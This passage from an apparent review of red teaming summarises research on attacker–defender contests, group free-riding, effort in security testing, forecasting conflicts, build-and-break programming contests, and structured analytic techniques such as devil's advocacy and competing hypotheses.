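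Attackers whose investments varied more won more rounds but ended up slightly poorer. It is hard to say how much being unpredictable helped them win, because an attacker who invests €9 will beat most defenders even if they expect it. Across the nine experiments, winning was much more strongly associated with very large investments than with variability. Willingness to overspend is still useful in red teaming, because an organisation that hires a red team wants to know its weaknesses and may be glad to pay for an attack that a profit-seeking criminal would have abandoned.

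### Free-riding and coordination in groups

Most red teams have several members, and each of them can leave the hard work to the others. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues studied this free-riding problem in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (2016) by setting groups of three attackers against groups of three defenders. Each person received 20 experimental euros and decided how much to put into their group's pool. If the attackers' pool was larger, they took everything the defenders had held back and split it equally. Otherwise, all six people kept what they had not contributed.

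If two attackers contribute 12 each, the third contributes nothing, and each defender contributes 6, the attackers win by 24 to 18. They share the 42 the defenders have left, so each contributor finishes with 22 and the free-rider with 34. If the defenders contribute 10 each instead, the attack fails, and the contributors finish with 8 each and the free-rider with 20. In both cases, the free-rider finishes 12 ahead of the other attackers. A free-riding defender has a similar advantage when the defence holds, but when it fails, all three defenders finish with nothing.

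The experiments involved 276 people in 46 of these matches. The theory predicts that, in equilibrium, attackers would contribute an average of 10.15 each, slightly more than the defenders' 9.77, and would win 32 percent of rounds. In the rounds played under the basic rules, attackers contributed about 2.4 less than predicted, defenders contributed about 0.9 more, and attackers won 22.5 percent of the time. These results are better evidence that attackers and defenders differ than the individual results are, because here the attackers fell short of the theory's predictions.

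De Dreu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first experiment, with 24 matches, players could punish members of their own group in half of the rounds, paying 1 to take 3 away from someone. The share of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23 to 13 percent. Attackers contributed more in total but didn't win any more often, so the extra money was wasted.

In half of the rounds of the second experiment, which had 22 matches, group members decided one after another, so the second and third could see the earlier decisions. The attackers' success rate rose from 20 to 35 percent under this procedure. Their total contributions did not reliably change, but individual attackers' contributions became more alike within each round. Defenders, who were already contributing at similar levels, behaved much the same under both procedures.

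De Dreu and colleagues conclude that attacking groups fail mainly because they coordinate badly. In a hypothetical contest against a steady defence of 30, three attackers who coordinate by each contributing 12 in one round and nothing in the next would win every other round. If they each contributed 6 in every round, they would spend the same amount and never win.

Some of the improvement in the second experiment may have come from less free-riding rather than better coordination, because deciding in turn also reduced the share of attackers who contributed nothing from 31 to 23 percent. Across rounds, the correlation between how well attackers coordinated and how often they won was 0.30, which leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. The two remedies' results are still useful to anyone running a red team, because pressing people to work harder did not raise the success rate, whereas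 letting them see what their colleagues were doing nearly doubled it.

Other researchers doubt that attacking groups always have the worse free-riding problem. Agner Fog, in a commentary on De Dreu and Gross, argues that defenders also have a reason to free-ride whenever they would each lose more by fighting than their own share of the loss they would prevent. Which side has the bigger problem depends on the sums involved. In the contest, every defender loses everything if the defence fails, and this rule alone makes free-riding less attractive to them. Joachim Hüffmeier and Jens Mazei point to experiments with a different game, in which groups could compete, cooperate or withdraw to safety. In one-off encounters, groups competed at least as often as they withdrew, which suggests they needed no special encouragement to attack.

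Fog's objection applies to blue teams. Employees do not usually lose all of their savings when their company suffers a breach, so a shared fate unites them much less than it unites defenders in the contest. Blue teams can also coordinate badly. In CISA's exercise, for example, there was confusion over authority at the government-services organisation.

### Attackers who choose the time and place

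De Dreu and Gross argue that attackers also tend to lose outside the laboratory. They examined almost 1,500 military disputes in which one state wanted to change the status quo and the other did not, and found that only 25 percent ended in favour of the state seeking change. Hostile takeovers of companies succeed less than 40 percent of the time.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments, because nobody assigned the roles at random. The political scientist Catherine Hafer points out in her commentary that whoever holds a territory has often had to win it from someone else, and whoever is trying to take it may have lost before. Defenders will then be stronger or more determined than attackers on average, even if defending doesn't change how people behave.

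The anthropologists William Buckner and Luke Glowacki think the contest underestimates attackers. They cite a study of 44 traditional societies in lowland South America that recorded 238 deadly violent events. An attacker died in only five. In many small societies, attackers usually ambush their enemies and go home if they find them awake. The figures don't give a success rate, because they exclude raids that attackers called off before anyone died. But they do show that attackers can keep their own risks very low when they choose the time and place.

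The contest rules out this kind of choice by making both sides decide at once about a single target. Simply letting the attacker see the defence first would not fix that. A defender who knew the attacker was watching could invest €5, just enough to make an attack unprofitable, and keep the other €5, which is more than the €4 average in the ordinary contest. Surprise attacks work because real defenders can't maintain the same defence everywhere and all the time.

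Computer networks have this weakness too. Suppose a network has three entrances, and the defenders guard each one 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who picks one entrance blindly gets in 30 percent of the time. One who can check all three and use an unguarded one gets in 66 percent of the time, because all three are guarded at once only 34 percent of the time. In a note, De Dreu and Gross mention a related game in which the attacker needs to win on only one front and the defender has to hold them all, but their main experiments do not test it.

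Their article allows for some of these objections. It treats the choice of when to attack as central to an attacker's success, and acknowledges that unequal resources or a change of roles over time could alter the results. It also warns that different kinds of conflict have their own norms, so a conflict's structure alone won't predict its outcome. These qualifications make the theory more plausible, but they also make the 30 percent average success rate a poor guide to any particular setting.

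Another objection is that it can be unclear who counts as an attacker. Political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues point out that leaders on both sides of a war usually claim to be defending themselves, as the US government did before invading Iraq in 2003. De Dreu and Gross make a similar observation, and explain it as a way for leaders to overcome people's reluctance to join an attack. The roles are clearer in a red-team exercise because the organiser assigns them. The players' motives may still differ from those in the contest, because a red team that works for the target's owner does not want to harm the target.

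### Effort in computer security

In the contest, effort is a sum of money that the experimenter can observe directly. Security researchers have tried to measure the effort of people breaking into real computer systems, usually by the time they spend working.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, used data from experiments in which students attacked a computer system and recorded the time they spent. They proposed that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still finding out how the system works and rarely succeed. In the standard attack phase, they use known methods and breach the system much more often. When those methods run out, attackers enter the innovative phase and have to invent new ones, so successes become rare again.

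During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour was the same however long the attacker had waited. For example, if breaches came every four hours on average, the chance of a breach in the next hour would be 22 percent, whether the last one was ten minutes or ten hours ago.

The three phases make it hard to treat hours of effort as interchangeable. An hour in the standard phase may produce a breach, while an hour in the learning phase mostly produces knowledge that becomes useful later. A red team that stops after one day without findings may have been about to start succeeding, while a team that finds nothing on its tenth day may have run out of methods. Both would record the same result for the day, but only the second has tested the system against the standard methods. Jonsson and Olovsson proposed the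 phases as a hypothesis based on student attackers, and professionals who already know the type of system might pass through the learning phase very quickly.

In *Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance*, Schudel and Wood (2000) proposed measuring a defence by the adversary work factor, which is the effort an attacker must put in to achieve a particular goal. They drew on red-team experiments in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. If a red team needs 20 hours to reach a protected file, and 60 hours after the owner adds a new defence, the defence has tripled the work factor for that team and that goal.

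This figure is more useful than a record of whether the team got in, since both attacks succeeded, but it is easy to misread. A team that attacks the same network twice will have learned something the first time, which makes the new defence look weaker than it is. A team with different skills might find a route that avoids the defence. The figure also depends on how hard the team worked during those hours.

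Defenders can increase an attacker's work without making the real systems harder to break into, for example by adding decoys, which are fake machines that look like worthwhile targets. In the Tularosa study, more than 130 professional red-teamers carried out a penetration test on a network. The researchers created four groups by varying whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that deception might be in use. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the participants' progress in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* and found that, compared with no deception, combining decoys with a warning had the greatest effect on the attackers.

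Attackers who know that some machines are fake can look out for them, but they also have reason to doubt the real ones, which may be why the warning didn't help them. The result also fits De Dreu and Gross's argument that defenders have a reason to advertise their strength, while attackers have a reason to hide theirs. In the contest, advertising works by persuading the attacker to stay out. Professional red-teamers can't stay out of a test they have agreed to do, so here the defence works by using up their time.

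Like money in the contest, hours of skilled work cannot be recovered after a failed attack, and people have to commit them before they know how strong the opposition is. A bug bounty researcher, who earns nothing without a finding, faces a decision much like the contest attacker's. If one company's software looks too well defended, the researcher can spend the week on another's.

The comparison is weaker for salaried red-teamers, who spend their employer's time instead of their own money. They have less reason to hold back when success looks unlikely, and perhaps less reason to persist when it looks close. Attacker investments in the contest therefore poorly predict how many hours a professional team will work.

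In the contest, a euro of attack cancels a euro of defence no matter who spends it, but the value of an hour of security work depends on skill, where the hour is spent, and what the attacker has already learned. A hundred hours spent securing one entry point do nothing against an attacker who has found another. The contest also starts afresh each round, whereas a red team that finds a working password one day can still use it the next unless the blue team has noticed.

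## Which kinds of expertise help against a human adversary

Attack expertise and domain expertise matter against a human opponent, and so do knowledge of the particular target and an understanding of how the opponent makes decisions.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether someone could steal opioids from its computerised drug cabinets. A penetration tester has attack expertise, and might break into the cabinets' software without knowing which drugs are worth stealing. A pharmacologist has the domain expertise to identify those drugs but couldn't break into the software. A nurse who has used the cabinets for years knows the target, including which cabinets staff leave open on busy night shifts. A detective who has interviewed dozens of drug thieves understands how the adversary decides, and may point out that most would rather bribe an employee than attack the software.

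Few organisations can afford all four people, so it helps to know how useful each kind of expertise is. The evidence is surprisingly weak for experts in how opponents make decisions, and somewhat stronger for people who have dealt with something very similar to the target.

### Predicting an opponent's decisions

Game theorists study situations like the contest between attacker and defender, and most people expect them to be good at predicting what the two sides of a conflict will do. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong told 77 academics, students, managers and others that guessing would predict a conflict's outcome correctly 28 percent of the time, then asked how often different groups would predict it correctly. The median answer was 50 percent for game theorists and 30 percent for novices.

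*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared these three methods on eight real conflicts. One was a takeover battle between two American phone companies. Another was a 1975 confrontation in which Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border because a new Syrian dam was holding back the Euphrates. Green disguised the names, gave participants a description and a list of possible decisions, and asked them to pick the most likely one. He left out the answers of anyone who recognised the conflict.

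In a third group, students acted out the conflict. Each played someone involved, and Green used the decision they reached as the forecast. He calls this simulated interaction. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students alone | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
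| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Phone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq–Syria water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The 23 game theorists made 101 forecasts and were no more accurate on average than students working alone, who made 354. The 105 forecasts produced by acting out the conflicts were right twice as often. The figures for individual conflicts are unreliable, since the game theorists made only seven forecasts about the takeover, for example, but acting out was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, acting out would do better in all eight by chance about once in 256 tries.

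Acting out a conflict takes more people per forecast than asking game theorists. Green's ten trial runs of the pay-grade dispute used 50 students, or five per forecast, whereas each game theorist could produce a forecast alone. But pooling the game theorists' forecasts would not have made them as accurate. When Green took the most common forecast for each of the eight conflicts, acting out the conflict gave the right answer for seven and the game theorists were right for three. Pooling helps only when the individual forecasts are better than guesses, and the game theorists' barely were.

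Experience didn't help either. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with more experience. Those who spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast were right 34 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for those who took longer. These gaps are too small to show that experience or extra time does harm, and people may have spent longer on the conflicts they found harder.

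### Were the conflicts unfair to game theorists?

Green's first study, in 2002, used five of these conflicts and got similar results. Erev and colleagues and Goodwin replied that game theory might suit some types of conflict better than others. Green therefore looked up which kinds of real conflict people had tried to forecast with game theory in published work, such as civil unrest and fights over a shared resource, and added three new conflicts of those kinds. The game theorists did better on these, averaging 39 percent compared with 26 percent on the original five. The students who acted them out averaged 63 percent.

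Green also checked whether acting out had done better only where the game theorists did very badly. Acting out reduced the error rate by 45 percent on the four conflicts the game theorists found hardest and by 49 percent on the four they found easiest.

This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green concedes he may have favoured conflicts that were easy to find information about. He and his colleagues drew up most of the lists of options after the conflicts had ended, which a forecaster in the middle of a crisis can't do. There is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so the study tested the judgement of people who know game theory rather than the theory itself. Green found no comparison of these methods by anyone except himself and Armstrong.

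The study also can't show whether expertise helps once people are playing roles, because no game theorists acted out the conflicts. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. A retired union negotiator may well play a union negotiator better than a student does, but the students scored 62 percent without that advantage.

A common piece of advice is to have one person imagine being the opponent, which would take much less effort than acting out the conflict. Green and Armstrong (2009) tested this on nine conflicts in *Role thinking* and found almost no benefit. The 27 naval postgraduate students they counted as experts were right in 31 percent of their 101 forecasts, and 103 second-year undergraduates were right in 33 percent of 107. Guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time, while forecasts based on acting out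 the conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

One plausible explanation is that a conflict's outcome depends on a chain of reactions, each provoked by the one before. A person working alone has to imagine the whole chain, and an early mistake spoils the rest. Players in a room produce the reactions themselves. If so, a war game with people on both sides should predict what the enemy will do better than a red team's memo.

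*Elusive Conflict Experts*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests instead that experts may predict poorly because conflicts are full of mixed strategies. If both sides choose partly at random, as the equilibrium of the attacker–defender contest requires, even someone who understood them perfectly would often predict wrongly. But randomness can't fully explain the experts' errors here, because the role-players faced the same randomness and predicted the conflicts much better.

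The post also quotes the summary of an experiment in which experts using unaided judgement forecast little better than novices. The experts were confident in their forecasts, but those with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. In these studies, an organisation would have gained nothing by picking its red team for seniority or confidence.

### Experience of similar cases

Experts did better when they had to reason from specific past cases. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list as many similar conflicts as they could, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the options they were given. An expert on the nurses' dispute might recall three earlier hospital strikes, rate one as very similar, and note that it ended in a compromise. An administrator, rather than the expert, then worked out the overall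 forecast from the ratings.

Forecasts made this way were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for unaided experts. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time, making their forecasts about as accurate as those made by acting the conflict out. Letting experts collaborate did not help.

The 60 percent figure rests on a correlation. Experience was not randomly assigned, and conflicts that bring two good analogies to mind may be easier to predict. Still, a red-team recruiter would probably learn more by asking candidates which similar cases they have worked on than by asking about their years of experience.

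### Building software and breaking it

In computer security, the closest equivalent to experience of a similar case is having built the kind of system under attack. Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, using three contests held in 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams. Ruef and colleagues had reported two of the contests in a 2016 conference paper of the same name.

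Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. First, teams wrote a program to the organisers' specification, such as a cash machine and a bank that exchange messages an attacker can intercept. Next, teams attacked one another's programs, with full access to the code. To report a flaw, a team had to submit a test that exposed it, and software usually checked the report. In the first contest, the software accepted only 38 percent of 24,796 reports. Finally, the builders could repair their programs and win back points when several reports described the same flaw.

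A security flaw was worth four times as much as an ordinary bug, and teams that found the same flaw split the points, so attackers had reason to look for flaws that others would miss. Most contestants were completing a series of online cybersecurity courses and had about ten years of programming experience on average. The others were university students. The results therefore describe fairly capable programmers, most of whom were probably not professional attackers.

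Parker and colleagues used regression, which estimates how much a result changes with one property of a team when the other properties in the model stay the same. The main estimates for each side were:

| Team property | Attackers: security flaws found | Builders: odds that attackers found a security flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra member | 1.2 more | 30% lower, just short of statistical significance |
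| Having built a working entry | 4.0 more | Does not apply |
| Years of programming | No clear link | No clear link |
| Automated analysis tools | No clear link | Not measured |
| Writing in C or C++ | Does not apply | 11 times as high as in languages such as Java or Go |

Having built a working entry was associated with as many extra flaws found as having three more people on the attacking team. The estimate for building is very uncertain, though, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 7.9 flaws. Of the 141 attacking teams, 115 had built a program good enough to qualify, 18 had tried and failed, and only eight had not tried. The comparison is therefore mostly between teams that could build the program and teams that couldn't, and the successful builders may have found more flaws because they were better programmers, not because of what they learned by building. To test whether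 building itself helps, an organiser would have to choose some teams at random to build first and send the others straight to attacking.

Parker and colleagues attribute the benefit of size to a team's ability to easily divide up code and read more of it. Their model assumes that every extra member adds the same number of flaws, so it could not have shown the diminishing returns that the coverage formula predicts. It also counts everything each team found, even if other teams found it too. In the first contest, builders submitted 375 repairs that dealt with 2,252 accepted reports, or about six reports per repair, so the builder may already have known about much of what an extra attacker found.

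The automated tools did not help much, although 24 percent of attacking teams used them. According to Parker and colleagues, they tend to find generic errors such as crashes, while the security flaws in these contests came more from faulty design or misuse of encryption. To find those flaws, an attacker had to understand what the program was meant to do. Knowledge of the programming language C, often treated as a mark of security skill, had no clear link with success on either side.

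### What helped the builders

For the builders, the early choice of programming language had a clearer link with security than team size or experience did. Attackers found security flaws in 17 of the 21 programs written in C or C++. The odds of containing a reported flaw were 11 times as high for these programs as for those in the statically typed group, which includes Java and Go. Parker and colleagues describe the C and C++ programs as 11 times as likely to contain one, but odds are not the same as probability. If a Java program had an even chance of containing a reported flaw, an otherwise similar C program would have a 92 percent chance.

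Teams had a reason to risk using C or C++, because programs in those languages ran faster and, before the attacks began, scored 112 points more on average than programs in the Java and Go group. A team expert enough to write the fastest program in the contest could still lose points for security later. Attackers could also see which language each program used and may have looked harder at the C programs, which may explain some of the security gap.

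If a two-person team's program had an even chance of containing a reported security flaw, the estimate for team size would put the chance for a similar three-person team at 41 percent. Again, this is only a correlation. Bigger teams may have been more motivated or had more total time to work.

Many builders put little work into the last phase. Repairs covered 23 percent of accepted reports in the first contest, 38 percent in the second and 45 percent in the third. The organisers changed the prizes for the third contest so that teams outside the top three could also win money, but they found no sign that this made teams repair more. Many builders left flaws in place even though they knew how to write the program and had a test that showed where it failed.

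### Dividing the work

Builders in these contests could design security in from the start, but most blue teams have to protect an existing system. Parker and colleagues mention student competitions, including the Collegiate Cyber Defense Challenge, in which contestants defend a system by finding its weaknesses and limiting the damage. Such a team needs to learn the system quickly, perhaps while someone is attacking it.

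Attackers and defenders also have different reasons to specialise. An attacking team can put its best person on the most promising way in and ignore the others. A defending team must watch everything at once, so it makes sense for one person to take email, another the network and a third the databases. But each specialist then sees only part of the attack. A strange email, an unusual login and a large download may each look harmless to the person who notices it, so the team needs someone who can connect the three and has the authority to act.

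In CISA's two exercises, the defenders who were unsure of their authority responded worse, which fits this account. But the two organisations differed in many other ways, and two cases are too few to show that clearer authority caused the better response. The build-and-break contests are also inconclusive. Larger teams did better at attacking and perhaps at building, as one would expect if they divided the work well, but the analysis doesn't cover how they divided it or whether members specialised.

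In 2018 Daniel Votipka, who also worked on the contests, and his colleagues published interviews with software testers, who examine a program before its release, and hackers, who examine it afterwards. According to *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, they derived a single discovery process common to both groups. If both groups follow much the same steps, differences in what they find probably depend more on what they know and can see. A tester on the developer's staff can ask a colleague how a feature is supposed to work. An outside hacker usually can't, but may have seen the same mistake in other companies' products.

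*The Industrial Age of Hacking* proposes adding a step to this process in which the team chooses what software to examine. A brilliant attacker who spends a month on a well-made program may find fewer flaws than an average attacker who chose a carelessly written one. The choice matters more because qualified experts are scarce, as Votipka (2020) notes in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*.

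### How expertise narrows a search

Expertise probably saves time mainly by helping testers choose where to look. If a program has 200 sections of code and one serious flaw, a tester who reads ten sections a day in random order, and recognises the flaw on reaching it, will take ten days on average to find it. A more experienced tester might pick out the 20 most suspicious sections and read them first. The search then takes about one day on average if the flaw is among them and about 11 days if it isn't, including the two days spent on the wrong sections.

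The average falls from ten days to four when the shortlist is right 70 percent of the time, and to eight even when it is right only 30 percent of the time. The shortlist is useless only if it is right 10 percent of the time or less, because 20 sections picked at random would do as well.

No experiment described here measured anyone's shortlist, so the evidence that experts search this way is indirect. People with direct experience of a similar case made better forecasts in the structured-analogies study, and people who had built a similar program found more flaws. In Nielsen's telephone-banking study, the usability specialists who also knew telephone systems found the most problems. All three comparisons are between people who already differed, so some of the advantage may come from ability or interest.

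The game theorists' poor results suggest that expertise narrows a search only if the expert has had a chance to learn which guesses are right. An attacker who submits a flaw in a contest quickly finds out whether it is real, but someone who studies conflicts in general may rarely predict a particular one and wait years to learn how it ended. This lack of feedback would also explain why extra years in the field made no difference, though neither Green nor Parker and colleagues tested its effect.

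People with a good shortlist are also tempted to stop at the end of it. If the shortlist includes the flawed section 70 percent of the time, a tester who stops after its 20 sections will miss the flaw 30 percent of the time. So will a team of five whose shared training gives them all the same shortlist. If four of them read the shortlist and the fifth read the other 180 sections, the team would be certain to find the flaw within 18 days.

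## What studies of structured challenge find

When the members of a team share a shortlist, one way to get someone to look beyond it is to order them to. Intelligence agencies have turned such orders into procedures called structured analytic techniques, which set out an analyst's reasoning step by step so that others can challenge it. American agencies have used these techniques more since wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a 2004 law directs analysts to use them.

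A technique could lead people to consider more alternatives, write better-argued reports, or reach more accurate judgements, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others. A doctor might list eight possible causes of a fever instead of two, and explain clearly why she favours one, but still pick the wrong cause.

Considering extra alternatives can make predictions worse. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios reduced the accuracy of people's predictions. One possible reason is that a vivid story makes an event seem more likely. Someone who gives a government a 15 percent chance of falling this year might imagine a coup, a lost election and a banking crisis, give each a 10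 percent chance of bringing it down, and end up at about 30 percent. Defenders of scenarios reply that agencies use them to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to make predictions.

### Three techniques and the errors they target

In devil's advocacy, the red team's assignment in the bin Laden case, a group typically starts by writing down its conclusion and the evidence and assumptions behind it. The advocate then attacks these, usually without having to propose an alternative, and the group either revises its conclusion or explains why it still holds. The procedure is meant to counter groupthink, a preference for consensus that leads people to discourage dissent, often without realising it.

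When competing teams are used, each team builds a full case for a different answer. American intelligence agencies call this Team A/Team B. Business researchers have studied a similar method called dialectical inquiry. One side presents a plan, the other presents a counterplan based on opposing assumptions, and the two debate before the group decides. Competing teams are also meant to counter groupthink, and they avoid the bland report that results when every contributor has to agree to every sentence.

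The analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to play down the rest. It also discourages people from settling on the first explanation that fits. For example, an analyst who wants to know why a neighbouring country's army is gathering at the border would list the possible explanations and the evidence, then mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.

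| Evidence | Planning an attack | Holding an exercise | Afraid of being attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks move to the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Army hospitals clear their beds | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Commanders cancel all leave | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| River-crossing equipment moves forward | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

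An analyst who already expects an attack may count the tanks as support for that view. The table shows that the tanks fit all three explanations, so they don't help anyone choose one. Analysts using this method concentrate on evidence against an explanation, and an attack ranks highest here because no evidence counts against it.

An attack may still be unlikely. If the army has gathered at the border 20 times before and attacked once, the base rate, meaning the chance of an attack before the analyst considers anything else, is 5 percent. If the other signs are together ten times as likely before an attack as at other times, the chance rises to about 34 percent, which is alarming but still well below even odds. The table has no place for the base rate. It also treats the hospital beds and the cancelled leave as separate evidence, when both may have followed from a single order. Critics of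 the method say that going through the evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from noticing such connections.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Much of the research on devil's advocacy comes from business schools. In an experiment published in 1986 by Schweiger, Sandberg and a colleague, groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better strategic decisions than groups that simply sought consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, tried to explain this with new data, comparing each group's work with the average of what its members could do individually. Groups that used either technique produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members' average, but consensus groups did not.

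Their explanation is that organised conflict makes better use of what individual members know. If four people would score 4, 5, 6 and 9 working alone, their average is 6. A group that compromises may end up near 6, while an argument gives the person who would score 9 a chance to persuade the others. Beating the average is a fairly low bar, though. A group that scores 7 beats it but would have done better by copying its best member.

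Devil's advocacy also helps, according to other summaries of the research. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past studies both techniques improved group performance compared with relying on an expert without organised conflict. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy as finding that individuals who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not.

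The choice between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry may depend on how much time a group has. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups came up with better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to produce their plans. The task was open-ended and had no correct answer, so the results are evidence about how well people argued but don't show whether their plans would have worked.

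The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned dissenter has the same effect as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments were all preprogrammed. Two of them agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. When the third dissented, the participant learned either that this was the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both versions. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were the participants' own and how many repeated others' arguments.

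Devil's advocacy seemed mainly to make people think of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent led them to think more widely. In a 2001 follow-up experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers varied whether the group knew the advocate's real opinion, and measured the number and quality of solutions. Sincere dissent did better than every version of devil's advocacy. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that a real difference of belief stimulates people's own thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

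Nemeth's results are compatible with Schwenk's because Schwenk's review compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. An assigned critic could easily be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's results do suggest a risk that a group will come out of the exercise more confident than before because it has rehearsed its answers to an opponent it didn't take seriously.

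De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members had preferred different options before the discussion, which suggests recruiting red-team members who already disagree. Nemeth points to experiments in which one person challenging a unanimous majority freed others to think for themselves, even when the challenger was mistaken. This benefit justifies including a dissenter but gives little reason to adopt the dissenter's estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser raised this objection to how the red team's figure was treated in the bin Laden case.

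### Tests of competing hypotheses

The analysis of competing hypotheses has done worse in experiments, especially when researchers measured accuracy. The earliest results were mixed. Artner and colleagues describe a 2000 study of analysts at American military intelligence centres, in which a structured method of testing hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one controlled experiment and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, a non-profit research company, the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among participants who had never worked in intelligence. If that pattern holds generally, experiments on students will make the technique look more useful to intelligence agencies than it is.

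*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of working analysts from the same cohort. One group had recently trained in the technique and used it to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses. The other had neither the training nor any instruction to use a structured technique. The trained analysts were marginally less accurate. Their probabilities were also less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more often. For example, chances of 60, 40 and 30 percent for three competing explanations can't all be right, because they add up to more than 100.

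Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) then found that analysts in this experiment who used the technique were less likely to take account of relevant base rates, which is the error in the border example. In another experiment that year, Martha Whitesmith found that the technique did not reduce confirmation bias or stop the order of the evidence from influencing how people interpreted it.

Richards Heuer, the former CIA officer who devised the technique, argued in 2009 for judging a technique by the quality of the analysis rather than by accuracy. He pointed out that circumstances change after an analyst writes a report, and that an estimate of 70 percent isn't wrong just because the event fails to happen. His objection is reasonable for real intelligence reports but much weaker for an experiment in which the researchers know the right probabilities.

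A better objection is that these experiments leave out much of what the techniques are for. Artner and colleagues note that researchers have generally tested individuals working alone, whereas agencies use the techniques to organise discussion among analysts and to show readers how the analysts reached a conclusion. Mandel and colleagues' experiment measured neither benefit. It also compared people who had trained in the technique and used it with people who had done neither, so it can't show whether a flaw lies in the method or the training.

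The fixed order of steps may be part of the problem. An experiment published in 2020 compared unaided reasoning, a typical technique with steps in a set order, and a more flexible web-based technique called TRACE. Among the participants, who were US online workers with at least a bachelor's degree, those using TRACE reasoned better than the other two groups. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had also designed TRACE, and a technical fault let some people in a comparison group comment on the source material, which affected 40 cases. The main measure was again the quality of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that flexibility would have corrected the errors Mandel and colleagues found.

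### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers have tried to evaluate structured techniques more broadly in three reviews. RAND's pilot study examined finished intelligence papers. Stephen Coulthart assessed 12 core techniques in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, using published research and a small experiment. A 2023 review covered research on three prominent techniques.

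| Review | Material | Devil's advocacy | Brainstorming | Competing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artner and colleagues | 63 intelligence papers | No example identified | Used in some papers, separate effect unclear | No example identified |
| Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* | Research on 12 techniques, plus an experiment with 21 students | Supported | Supported | Supported |
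| 2023 review | Research on three techniques | Supported | Supported | Not supported |

Artner and colleagues read 63 papers: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the US agencies, and 20 from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Eighteen used structured techniques. These generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. They were also somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgements and at logical argument.

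Ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, a technique that involves describing several futures, so they would naturally describe more futures than papers that didn't use it. Agencies also chose which topics got the treatment, and the reviewers knew which papers had used a technique when they judged them. The reviewers didn't check whether any of the papers turned out to be right. They present the pilot as a demonstration of how a larger study could work, and it is better evidence that the techniques change analysts' writing than that they improve their beliefs.

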